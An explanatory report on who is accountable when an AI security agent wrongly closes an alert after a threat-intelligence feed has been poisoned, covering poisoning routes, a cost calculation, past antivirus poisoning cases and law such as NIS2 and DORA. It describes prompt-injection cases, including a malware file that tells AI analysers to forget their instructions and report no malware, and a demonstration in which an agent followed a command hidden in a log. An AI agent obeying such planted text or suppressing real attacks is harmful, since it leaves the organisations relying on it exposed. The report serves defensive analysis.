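# Accountability when a security agent suppresses an alert because of poisoned threat intelligence

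## How a security agent suppresses an alert, and what owning that decision means

Organisations with large computer networks usually have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors their systems and handles alerts. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to dismiss it or pass it on for investigation. Software companies now sell security agents, AI systems that gather evidence on alerts and can suppress them without human approval. Suppressing an alert means closing, hiding or downgrading it so that no person investigates it.

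Some of the agent's evidence comes from outside the organisation, through threat-intelligence feeds that companies, public agencies and sharing communities publish. These feeds provide regularly updated data on which addresses, files and behaviour are hostile or harmless. Poisoning a feed means planting false information in it so that those who rely on it make wrong decisions. If a false entry marks an attacker's address as harmless, the agent may suppress the alert on a real attack. Somebody then has to answer for that decision: the deploying organisation, which runs the agent; the vendor, which made and sold it; the intelligence supplier, which published the feed; or the supervisor, whose job is to approve, monitor or review what the agent does.

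### From detection rule to verdict

Detection rules scan records of activity, such as logins or connections to outside addresses, and issue an alert when a pattern matches. The alert joins a queue, where analysts or software screen it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) models the first screening step as a function that takes an alert's measured features and returns either pass or suppress.

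SOCs need that step because rules fire far too often. In one large SOC whose data the survey cites, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Suppression is appealing because nearly every alert a filter suppresses in such a SOC should be suppressed. But this also means that a rare mistake sits among thousands of correct closures that look just like it.

Google's manual *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how one commercial agent investigates an alert. By default the agent waits five minutes after the alert appears so that it can include events that arrive late. It reads the alert's own details first and stops there if it rates the alert low risk. Otherwise it gathers several kinds of evidence at once. It looks up file fingerprints, addresses and domain names in Google's threat intelligence, checks when each first and last appeared on the network, searches for related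 traffic, and rebuilds the chain of programs behind the suspicious act. The findings determine what it searches for next, and it can repeat this several times. It ends with a verdict of true positive (a real threat) or false positive (a false alarm), a confidence level and a written explanation. The investigation takes about a minute on average and 20 minutes at most.

Google's *Agentic Automation* gives customers an example in which a high-confidence false-positive verdict closes the alert automatically, while a verdict with low or medium confidence sends it to an analyst. Microsoft builds the closing step into its own triage agent, which runs when a supported alert appears, resolves the alert if it finds a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds a real threat. In either design, if the agent confidently mistakes a real threat for a false alarm, the system closes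 the alert without sending it to an analyst.

Builders can design a system to favor escalation, up to a point. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) splits triage among several cooperating agents and escalates an alert whenever any one line of inquiry calls for it. Yet it classes alerts with too little evidence to decide among those that need no action. On alerts that did need action, the system scored 0.78 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The results table does not report misses separately, although they matter most for suppression.

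### What separates an agent from a script

SOCs were automating work long before AI agents, using playbooks, which are scripts that carry out the same steps in the same order every time. A script might look up an address and close the alert if the address is on an allow-list, a list of things to treat as harmless. Somebody wrote that condition, and anyone with access can read it. An adviser at the vendor Splunk points out in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that when scripted automation failed, the cause was usually clear: a rule misfired, a setting needed changing, or a data source was missing.

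An agent chooses its own searches and weighs the results. In an article for The Hacker News, the vendor Prophet Security says that basic automation checks a file's fingerprint and stops, while an agent should go on to compare identity, device and network records. Checking more sources gives some protection against a bad feed entry, since other evidence may contradict it. But because the agent does the weighing itself, nobody has written down how much the feed entry counts when the other evidence is limited.

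### The hospital case

In an invented case, a hospital group runs a vendor's security agent. The security chief, who heads the SOC, has allowed the agent to close any alert it rates a false positive with high confidence. The chief has also used a connection the vendor built to link the agent to a feed from a community whose members share what they know about attacks.

At 03:10 a detection rule fires because a server has contacted an unknown address. The agent searches the logs and finds nothing else unusual. It looks up the address in the feed, which lists it as a harmless server for software updates. The agent returns a false-positive verdict with high confidence and closes the alert. The night analyst, who is working through the open alerts, never sees it. An attacker had hijacked a community contributor's account and used it to post the false feed entry. Nine days after the agent closes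 the alert, the attacker encrypts the hospital's files.

Hospitals already use agents to triage alerts. Microsoft claims on its *Security Copilot* page that St. Luke's University Health Network saves nearly 200 hours a month because the triage agent handles thousands of false-positive phishing alerts. That is a vendor's success story, and it concerns suspicious emails. But Microsoft is now previewing a wider set of alerts, including one for uncommon connection attempts, which is close to what happened at 03:10.

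### An error that nobody hears about

A wrongly suppressed alert (a false negative) is harder to notice than most mistakes in automated defence because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. If an agent wrongly cuts a laptop off from the network, the user calls the help desk. If it blocks a legitimate website, staff notice within hours. But when it wrongly suppresses an alert, the server keeps running and the alert leaves the queue, so the mistake may go undiscovered until someone finds a ransom note.

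Alert suppression poses a problem for a sensible rule about how much freedom to give an agent. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the firm Dariel, argues that the level of automation should depend on an action's consequences. Actions with limited impact that people can easily undo need little or no approval, and the agent's authority should shrink as actions become harder to reverse or reach further. He counts closing "obvious false positives" among the useful work that an agent can do. Closing an alert is among the safest actions if safety is judged by ease of reversal, since an analyst can change the classification in a few clicks. But closing the alert also removes the analyst's reason to look at it again, and if the alert was real, the harm depends on what the attacker does next.

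Microsoft's product attaches an explanation to every alert it processes and keeps audit logs. In the hospital case, that record would look reassuring because it would show that the agent checked the address and that a trusted feed listed it as harmless. The performance figures would look fine too, because the count of "incidents addressed" that Microsoft shows customers includes incidents the agent wrongly classified as false alarms.

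People also miss many alerts. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), written for Prophet Security, which sells a triage agent, presents a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. On average, their organisations left about 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material. This is the best argument for agents. But people are less likely to take a second look at a suppressed alert than at one nobody got to, because the suppressed alert already has a verdict while the other is visibly unfinished work.

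### What it means to answer for the decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Bovens defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation.

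Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition applies easily here. The security chief is an actor, and the hospital's board is a forum that can question and dismiss the chief. The hospital group answers to regulators and courts, the vendor answers to the hospital group as far as its contract provides, and the sharing community answers, perhaps rather weakly, to its members. When many people in an organisation contributed to an outcome, a forum can call the organisation as a whole (the hospital group), start with the person at the top (the security chief), or judge each individual (such as the night analyst) by their own contribution.

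The agent is not an actor in this sense because, although it can produce a full account of its searches, no forum can make it face consequences. The Splunk adviser similarly says that an AI does not explain itself to a board or reassure a regulator, so those conversations stay with the organisation, usually with its chief information security officer. The agent's log does not amount to accountability either. Bovens separates transparency from accountability because publishing information does not by itself mean that any particular forum scrutinises it.

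Being accountable for harm is different from having caused it. The attacker caused the encryption, and the hijacked account, the feed entry, the agent's verdict and the security chief's setting were all part of the causal chain. Tracing that chain is only part of establishing accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a scholarly volume, quotes a formulation by Olsen that includes establishing facts and assigning causality, but also applying standards to conduct and building the means to sanction it.

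Moral blame differs from accountability because it depends on what people knew and could have done. The attacker deserves blame, but the night analyst, who never saw the alert, does not. The security chief may have taken every care and still owe the board an explanation, which the board may accept. Legal liability is narrower than accountability. A court decides whether someone breached a legal duty and what follows, but a board can dismiss a security chief who broke no law. Bovens treats legal accountability as one of several types, and as the least ambiguous, because courts work from detailed standards.

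Fully owning a decision means explaining it, putting it right and bearing its consequences. In the hospital case, these duties are split among several parties. The security chief can explain why the agent had authority to close such an alert. Only the vendor can explain why the agent gave one feed entry so much weight, and only the sharing community can explain how someone was able to use a hijacked account to vouch for an address.

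Responsibility for repair is divided similarly. The community can withdraw the entry, which protects its other members. The vendor can change how the agent treats an address that only one source calls harmful or harmless. The hospital group has to restore its files and find out what else the attacker touched. The hospital group and patients whose treatment is delayed bear the losses first, and whether any of those losses shift to the vendor or the community depends on contracts, insurance and the courts. An insurer might therefore pay in full without being able to explain the failure, even if a vendor that can explain it pays nothing.

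### Three ways to supervise the agent

Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes orders and limits that apply before anything has happened. Supervising an agent is a kind of control and has three modes.

- **Approval before the act:** the agent proposes to close an alert and a person confirms or refuses. Practitioners call this a human in the loop.
- **Monitoring with power to stop:** the agent acts alone while a person watches and can interrupt it. This is a human on the loop.
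- **Review afterwards:** a person examines closed alerts later, either all of them or a sample, and reopens the wrong ones.

SOCs can require direct approval for some decisions and use supervised automation for others, as Aaron Bugal of the vendor Sophos recommends in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*. He also recommends reviewing completed investigations, especially in the first 90 to 180 days of a deployment.

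If the hospital had required approval, the night analyst would have seen the proposed closure and the agent's reasons for it at 03:10. With monitoring, the analyst could have halted the agent (Microsoft's has a pause control), but this closure would have looked like all the others in the stream. With review, a reviewer would have had nine days to catch the mistake, but only if they picked this alert and had some reason to doubt the feed. The choice of mode also changes who has to explain the closure, because an analyst who clicks "approve" has taken part in the decision, unlike one who never saw the alert.

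### How far agents now suppress alerts unaided

Survey estimates from 2026 differ on how many SOCs use agents, and most come from vendors. Strike48, a vendor, polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, and 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* reports that Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, put active use of agentic AI at 25% of security teams, with another 20% running closed pilots.

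The SANS Institute, a training organisation, asked more broadly about AI tools. It surveyed 444 practitioners and ran a parallel poll of 69 executives (SANS, 2026). According to the summary on Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) page, 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Some of the spread between surveys must come from differences in the questions, since an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot is using an AI tool but has not deployed an agent.

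Fewer security teams let an agent close alerts alone than use one. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of respondents ran AI in their SOC, and 57% of those required a person to review every verdict before closure. The other 43% did not report such a requirement, but they number only about 43 respondents, a small base for any general claim. Forty percent of the AI users had senior analysts check a sample of verdicts, and 5% had no formal validation process. None granted full unsupervised autonomy. Strike48, by contrast, found that 30% of teams allow "high or full autonomy", 23% let agents act within set boundaries, and 47% keep people executing or pre-approving actions. Neither set of figures includes the share of alerts that agents close without human review.

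The trend toward letting security agents act alone is clearer than how much autonomy they have now. A vendor's column, Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), describes a common route in which an analyst approves the agent's recommendations until it has a record of accurate conclusions on a category of alert, and the team then lets it act alone within limits. Microsoft's agent is generally available for phishing reports, but its handling of cloud and identity alerts is still in preview.

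Evidence on how often these agents are wrong comes mostly from their vendors. Google claims that its agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that the announcement included no false-positive rates. CrowdStrike claims over 98% accuracy for its triage agent, measured against its own analysts' decisions, and leaves customers to decide when to close an alert. Ndichu and colleagues found few studies from working SOCs, and they class even a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot as vendor or preprint evidence.

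Overall accuracy is a poor guide to missed attacks. In a SOC where one alert in ten thousand is real, an agent that suppressed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time while missing every real attack. Real attacks may well make up a larger share of CrowdStrike's detections than of alerts in general.

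## How poisoned intelligence gets a real alert suppressed

In the hospital case, the agent worked as its makers intended. The attacker tampered with a source the agent consulted, not with the agent itself. Attackers can do this in several ways, which differ in what the agent reads.

### Where false information gets in

The hospital's attacker used the simplest method, planting a false "harmless" entry in an allow-list or in a reputation feed, which rates addresses and files. The supplier passes the entry on to every subscriber, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of them run an agent. Some lists, such as rankings of the most visited websites, are compiled by software from measurements and have no contributors to impersonate. But if a security team treats the top-ranked sites as harmless, an attacker may only have to make a hostile site look popular.

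An attacker can also publish a false report for the agent to find and reason from. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) surveys software that extracts warning signs from threat reports, news articles, social media and hacker forums, some of which anyone can post to. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) describes how an attacker might exploit such sources. A report of an invented flaw in the Firefox browser could divert defenders, and a report that misdescribes a real flaw could lead them to guard against the wrong attack. The example closest to alert suppression is "negative" intelligence, the paper's term for a post claiming that a genuine warning is false, which lowers the system's confidence in the warning. A security agent could similarly find a plausible but false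 article that attributes a certain pattern of connections to a faulty software update.

The remaining route relies on volume. Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, describe two theoretical attacks of this kind. In the first, called "Denial-of-Intelligence", someone floods a sharing platform with bogus entries so that the first victim's true report gets lost among them. Subscribers already have trouble picking out what matters. A survey cited in the paper counted over 250 million indicators (traces such as addresses and file fingerprints) shared across such platforms every day. In the second, an attacker could supply false detection rules that subscribers' systems load automatically. The rules would fire on legitimate traffic, and a real attack could hide among the false alarms.

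An agent that has seen a rule misfire hundreds of times has good reason to discount its next alert. A rule can misfire that often without any attacker. Intezer's *When the whole company adopts AI* (2026), a security vendor's study of alerts about companies' use of AI, found that one detection at one customer, set off by a developer's coding agent doing normal work, produced 55% of all the alerts rated critical. The automated triage suppressed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and escalated 5.4% to a person, and Intezer advises SOCs to be suspicious of severity labels on AI activity. That advice is sensible if nobody has tampered with the data, but an attacker who can make a rule misfire on purpose can bring the same suspicion on a true alert.

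### False facts and hidden instructions

All these routes give the agent false facts. In prompt injection, an attacker instead hides an instruction in material the agent will read, hoping the agent obeys it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a malware prototype that Check Point Research found in June 2025. The file contained a command for any AI analyser to forget its previous instructions and report that it had detected no malware. The command did not work on the models the researchers tried.

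Other attempts have been more successful in the laboratory. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, from the vendor PointGuard AI, describes a demonstration in which a security tool correctly blocked and logged a hostile request. An AI agent reviewing the log then followed an instruction inside the request and redirected some of the organisation's internet traffic to the attacker. PointGuard AI warns against assuming that the high success rate applies to every model.

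A false listing is harder to filter out than a hidden instruction. Log entries shouldn't contain commands, so a filter can look for them, and a builder can try to design an agent that takes orders only from its operator. But a false listing has the same format as a true one and arrives through the same channel, and the agent should act on such listings, since that is why the hospital subscribed. To tell them apart, a filter would need to know whether the address really is harmless, which is what the agent consulted the feed to find out.

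Khurana and colleagues tried to address this by judging how credible a post looked. They collected 14,500 posts from security forums on Reddit, had graduate students label a sample as credible or not, and kept the 1,206 on which the labellers agreed well enough. They then trained a classifier on the security terms in each post, along with facts about the post and its author. It was right 71.5% of the time on a balanced set, compared with 50% for guessing. Strong signs of credibility included the reputation of the sites a post linked to and the author's standing with other users. An attacker who hijacks a respected member's account, as in the hospital case, would gain that standing.

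Four years later, Dunnett and colleagues still described a reliable test for false intelligence as an open problem. They discuss platforms that would take a deposit from contributors and keep it if their intelligence proved false, or would lower their reputation scores. Both schemes need someone to establish first that the intelligence was false. If the checkers wrongly judge accurate intelligence to be false, an honest contributor loses the deposit or some reputation.

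### Cases from shared intelligence

The best-documented cases come from the antivirus industry, where companies exchange suspicious files through VirusTotal. This Google-owned service runs many vendors' scanners on each file and shares the results.

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to the Kaspersky analyst Kalkuhl (2010). He blamed how reviewers tested antivirus products. They used far too many files to check each by hand, so they counted many as malicious because other scanners did. A product could lose marks for leaving a clean file alone, so copying rivals' verdicts helped its score.

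Kaspersky followed with its own experiment, made public in early 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. It claimed that after ten days, up to 14 other vendors were flagging files from the falsely detected group. *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a response from its competitor ESET, pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one product had only called them suspicious. Some scanners might have reacted to the files themselves without copying anyone. But ESET agreed that a vendor who added detections without checking the sample could start a cascade of errors across the industry. A later statement on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, says that the company and one of its critics agreed on all the major points.

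Boris Sharov, who ran the rival firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had done something similar. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half did within a week. These figures are from his memory.

In August 2015 Reuters published a much more serious allegation from two anonymous former employees, who said Kaspersky had secretly sabotaged competitors for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. By their account, its engineers injected bad code into common, legitimate software and sent the doctored files anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' scanners began flagging the doctored files, and then flagged the clean originals too because they looked so similar.

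Kaspersky denied the accusations in a statement carried by SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors*, calling them "meritless and simply false". It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with harmless files, which it had publicised itself, and said an unknown party had attacked it the same way in 2012. A manager at Symantec, another antivirus company, said his firm had investigated the attacks without finding the culprit and did not suspect Kaspersky.

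There is little doubt that somebody made such files. Microsoft's antimalware research director, Dennis Batchelder, told Reuters that customers called one day in March 2013 to complain that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. He took about six hours to work out that someone had put bad code into a legitimate file. Over the following months, his team found thousands more altered files. AVG, another antivirus vendor, described waves of bad samples over about four years. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky with the printer incident, and nobody has publicly proved who was responsible.

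McAfee's researchers found another case on VirusTotal after noticing an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, explains that someone had used a tool to generate many variants of one original file and uploaded them within a short time. The variants shared the same creation time, and some would not run. An older catalogue entry, Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that several vendors still classified them as the ransomware, and that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify the family. Neither entry identifies the uploader or describes an attack that got through as a result.

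The 2024 attack on Tor required no access to an intelligence platform. Tor is a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides its users' locations. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the project's blog, describes how someone sent out connection attempts with forged return addresses, so that Tor relays appeared to be scanning other people's machines. Automated systems then sent abuse complaints to the companies hosting the relays. The attacker was apparently trying to get the relays' addresses onto blocklists. A few relays went offline for a time, users noticed nothing, and on 7 November investigators traced the source and shut it down. A complaint could rest on very little evidence. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, a message on the operators' mailing list, one operator reported a complaint about nine forged connection attempts over two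 days.

False intelligence can also arise without an attacker. The AI Incident Database records a 2026 lawsuit in which the startup MeetingTV alleges that a threat-intelligence firm's AI-hallucinated report falsely linked it to Chinese espionage. As far as the record shows, no court has tested that claim yet.

Each of these cases involved making something harmless look hostile or, in McAfee's case, making broken files pass for working ransomware. The hospital's attacker made something hostile look harmless, so the evidence applies only in part. The antivirus cases show that a false verdict can spread through companies that trust one another. But those companies had a commercial reason to copy "hostile" verdicts and no comparable reason to copy "harmless" ones. A SOC overwhelmed by false alarms has the opposite incentive, because each "harmless" listing its agent accepts saves an investigation.

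One remedy for the earlier attacks also gave later attackers a target. In 2015 VirusTotal began asking large software makers for details of their genuine files, so that antivirus companies could ignore mistaken detections of them. The resulting list protects printer software from a false "hostile" verdict, but an attacker would also benefit from getting a hostile file onto it. These accounts show no sign that anyone has done so.

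### No confirmed case of a deceived security agent

As of October 2026, no AI agent appears to have been publicly confirmed to have suppressed an alert on a real attack because someone poisoned its intelligence feed. Thirteen case studies that MITRE added to its catalogue between December 2025 and March 2026 include poisoned software tools and documents with hidden commands, but no such suppression. The closest case is the malware prototype with the planted "no malware" message, which was a failed prompt injection.

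The closest match to the hospital case is *SC-012*, a fictional training scenario from Nexus SecOps. In it, a security agent refreshes its knowledge every 15 minutes from a company's internal wiki, which contains poisoned articles. One article lists the attacker's server as a known-safe monitoring device. Another, which is part false fact and part instruction, advises closing alerts from a range of addresses without investigation.

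The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the attack hasn't happened. Microsoft's customers called about their printers and Tor's volunteers heard from their hosting companies, but a wrongly suppressed alert prompts no such complaint. Even after discovering a break-in, the victim would have to find the suppressed alert, identify the listing that caused the suppression, and learn that somebody had planted it. On the other hand, attackers may have easier ways to avoid detection. Nobody has figures showing how common the attack is.

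### What a planted listing does to the odds

A little poisoning can turn a sensible suppression into a bad one, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being a real attack, and the address behind it is hostile if the attack is real and harmless otherwise. An unpoisoned feed lists 90% of harmless addresses as harmless, but through ordinary error it also lists 1% of hostile addresses as harmless.

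Out of 10,000 such alerts, 500 are attacks and 9,500 are false alarms. The feed lists 8,550 of the false alarms as harmless, along with 5 of the attacks. An alert with a "harmless" listing therefore has a 5 in 8,555 chance of being an attack, or about 0.06%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack | listed harmless) = (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0006

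Now suppose each attack has a 10% chance of coming from an address that the attacker has already planted as "harmless". On average, 50 of the 500 attacks then have planted listings, and ordinary error produces "harmless" listings for 1% of the other 450, or 4.5. So a hostile address has a 10.9% chance of being listed as harmless, up from 1%. When an alert's address is listed as harmless, the chance that the alert is an attack rises to 54.5 in 8,604.5, or about 0.63%.

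Whether that matters depends on costs. If an investigation costs $50 and a missed attack costs $10,000, investigating pays once the chance of an attack exceeds 50/10,000, or 0.5%. (This assumes that an investigation always finds the attack.)

| | Honest feed | 10% of attacks have a planted listing |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms listed as harmless | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Attacks listed as harmless | 5 | 54.5 |
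| Chance that a listed alert is an attack | 0.06% | 0.63% |
| Average loss from suppressing one | $5.84 | $63.34 |
| Cost of investigating one | $50 | $50 |
| Cheaper choice | Suppress | Investigate |

The decision flips at a planting rate of about 7.7%, or roughly one attack in 13. The 10% planting rate is a share of attacks, not of listings. At that rate, planted entries make up only 50 of the roughly 8,600 "harmless" listings the agent meets, or under 0.6%. A feed can therefore be more than 99% accurate and still lead the agent to the wrong decision.

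Overall accuracy would again be a poor warning sign, since it would fall only from 99.94% to 99.37% if the agent suppressed every listed alert. The feed's 1% error rate doesn't help either if it was measured before the poisoning began, because it reflects only accidental listings. Those fall on hostile addresses more or less at random, while an attacker plants a listing for the address he is about to use.

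The invented 5% rate of real attacks is high compared with the roughly 0.01% in the large SOC mentioned earlier. At that lower rate, with a missed attack costing $10,000, suppression stays cheaper even with the poisoned feed. But an attack that encrypts a hospital group's files can cost far more. If a missed attack costs $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.0005%. The chance of an attack behind a "harmless" listing is about 0.0001% with the honest feed and 0.0012% with the poisoned one, so the poisoning again makes suppression the more expensive choice.

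The calculation treats the listing as the only new information. An agent that also finds suspicious logins in the hospital's own records should raise its estimate, perhaps by a lot. Experiments are needed to determine how readily agents accept a poisoned source when they have little other evidence.

A flood of false alarms instead lowers the initial 5% chance that an alert is real. Suppose a rule normally fires on 5 attacks and 95 harmless events, and an attacker triggers enough false alarms to raise the harmless events to 1,900. The chance that an alert is real drops to about 0.26%, which is below the $10,000 threshold even before the agent consults any feed. Suppressing these alerts then costs less on average, and the attacker can wait for the SOC to adopt that policy before attacking.

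## The case for holding the deploying organisation accountable

Whether an agent should close an alert depends partly on how much harm a missed attack would do, as the earlier calculation showed. Unlike the vendor and the sharing community, the hospital group can know this for a particular hospital server, which is one reason to hold it accountable for the closure at 03:10.

### The argument and its four premises

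The case for holding the deploying organisation accountable runs as follows:

1. The organisation has a duty to protect its systems and the data on them.
2. It chose to let the agent suppress alerts, and it chose the feeds.
3. It alone knows which of its systems matter most.
4. Delegating a task does not delegate the duty behind it.

The duty in the first premise existed before the hospital group deployed the agent. The group collected its patients' records and runs the machines their treatment depends on, and the patients can protect neither. They have no contract with the vendor and have probably never heard of the sharing community. If the group could simply refer them to the vendor, their only recourse would be a company that never promised them anything.

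The second premise concerns the human decision behind the automated one. The security chief decided that the agent could close alerts like this one without anyone seeing them, even though nobody at the hospital decided to close this particular alert. As the Splunk adviser writing in TechRadar puts it, "Approving agentic AI means delegating judgement". The chief could have made the agent recommend closures for an analyst to confirm, or kept the community feed out of its evidence. Either would have taken more of the analysts' time, which is a legitimate reason for choosing otherwise, but the chief is responsible for justifying that choice.

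Two machines on the hospital's network show how much the third premise matters. Losing a display screen in the lobby would cost $10,000, and losing a server full of patient records would cost $10 million. Suppose again that 0.01% of the alerts on each are real, that an investigation costs $50, and that the feed lists 90% of harmless addresses as harmless, along with 1% of hostile ones through ordinary error. For the lobby screen, an investigation is worth the cost only if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.5%. Even if every attacker planted a listing first, the chance of an attack behind a "harmless" listing would be only about 0.011%, so the agent should go on closing those alerts. For the records server, the threshold is 0.0005%. The chance exceeds that once about 4.5% of attacks have a "harmless" listing, about 3.5% planted by attackers and the rest due to ordinary error. A vendor can build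 a setting that treats the two machines differently, but the hospital has to specify which is which.

Practitioners mostly argue from the fourth premise. In *Don't Anoint the Agents*, a blog post about security agents, Trent (2026) writes that delegating a task to an agent "does not delegate the accountability". Closing an incident is one of his examples, and he thinks no board, regulator or victim will accept "the model decided" as an answer. *The 3 a.m. Question*, by the security vendor D3 Security, imagines an unattended alert much like the hospital's and concludes that when the machine acts, "the organization that deployed it is accountable".

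The fourth premise, taken as a general rule, is less secure than these writers suggest. In common-law countries, someone who carefully picks a competent independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. Courts make exceptions for non-delegable duties. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority owed such a duty to a pupil who was badly injured in a swimming lesson run by a contractor, partly because the child was vulnerable, was in the school's care, and had no say in how the school arranged the lesson. Hospital patients are in a similar position, but that doesn't mean a court would extend the exception to the hospital's computer security.

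The contractor rule is harder for the hospital group to use because the agent is software and cannot take over a legal duty. The vendor could, but it sold a product that the hospital group set up and ran itself. An organisation that pays an outside company to run its whole SOC would have a better claim to have handed the work to somebody responsible.

Splunk sells software for SOCs and D3 sells them an AI product, so both benefit if their customers accept accountability. D3 also argues that an accountable organisation needs a complete record of what its AI did, which is a feature of the product it is advertising. These interests don't make the premises false, but the premises show only that the deploying organisation is accountable. A vendor would need a further argument to show that nobody else is.

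### What the law requires

European and American regulators already put security duties on the organisation that owns the systems, whatever tools it uses. NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and member states had to write it into national law by October 2024. It covers sectors such as energy, banking and health, and a large hospital group would normally be an "essential entity", the more strictly supervised of its two classes.

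Article 21, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires these organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the organisation's size, and how likely and severe incidents are. The required measures include handling incidents, securing the supply chain, and assessing whether the measures work. An organisation that let an agent close alerts and never checked a sample of them would struggle to show that it had assessed whether its measures worked.

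Under Article 20, management bodies must approve and oversee the security measures, and their members must have training. Member states must ensure that these bodies "can be held liable" when the organisation breaks Article 21. After a significant incident, the directive also requires the organisation to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the likely root cause, so the hospital group would have to explain the attack even though the vendor and the sharing community hold some of the necessary information.

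The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a stricter EU law for banks, insurers and other financial firms, wouldn't apply to the hospital, but it comes closest to writing the non-delegation argument into law. Advisera's *Article 5* reproduces the clause under which the management body must "bear the ultimate responsibility" for the firm's technology risk. Boards already had some responsibility for this risk, as Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* notes, but DORA makes it an explicit matter of corporate governance. Article 28 adds that a firm using outside technology suppliers stays fully responsible for meeting its obligations.

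DORA also comes close to regulating the handling of alerts directly. After a major incident disrupts a firm's core activities, Article 13 requires a review of how promptly the firm responded to security alerts and how well it escalated the incident. A bank in the hospital's position would, in effect, have to report that its agent responded to the alert within minutes but did not escalate it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers patient records because they are personal data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the ability to keep data available and a process for regularly testing the safeguards. Ransomware can therefore lead to a breach of the GDPR even if nobody steals a file. The duty falls on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and on any processor that handles data on the controller's behalf. A vendor whose agent reads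 patient data for the hospital may well be a processor, with a security duty of its own.

In the United States, duties vary by state and industry. New York's financial regulator has a cybersecurity rule, Part 500, for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. Each firm must appoint a chief information security officer and have a policy for the security of its suppliers, and its governing body must oversee the security programme. A firm may hire an outside company to provide this officer, but it remains responsible for compliance. New York adopted a separate cybersecurity rule for hospitals in 2024.

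| Law | Who must comply | Individuals with named duties | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in critical sectors, including health | Board members | Orders to fix failings; for essential entities, fines with a ceiling of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; temporary management bans |
| DORA | Financial firms | Board members | Penalties set by national law, in some cases on individual board members |
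| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors of personal data | None | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; compensation claims |
| New York Part 500 | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | The security chief and the highest-ranking executive, who both sign a yearly statement on compliance | Civil penalties |

In the EU, if a data-protection authority fines the hospital group under the GDPR, Article 35 of NIS2 stops the cybersecurity authority from fining it again for the same conduct, though that authority can still issue orders.

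These laws require reasonable security, so not every missed attack is a violation. Even a well-defended hospital can be breached by a clever attacker. Before penalising an organisation under NIS2, the authorities must consider whether it was negligent and what it did to prevent or limit the damage. The law therefore strongly supports the first premise, and DORA supports the fourth for financial firms. But a regulator would still have to show that this agent, with these permissions and this feed, fell short of what was appropriate.

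### Board, security chief or team

NIS2 and DORA place the main duty on the board. Its members have to approve and oversee the measures the organisation relies on, though they need not understand how the agent weighs evidence. If the hospital's board never learned that software could close alerts without human review, either the board failed to ask or the security chief failed to tell it.

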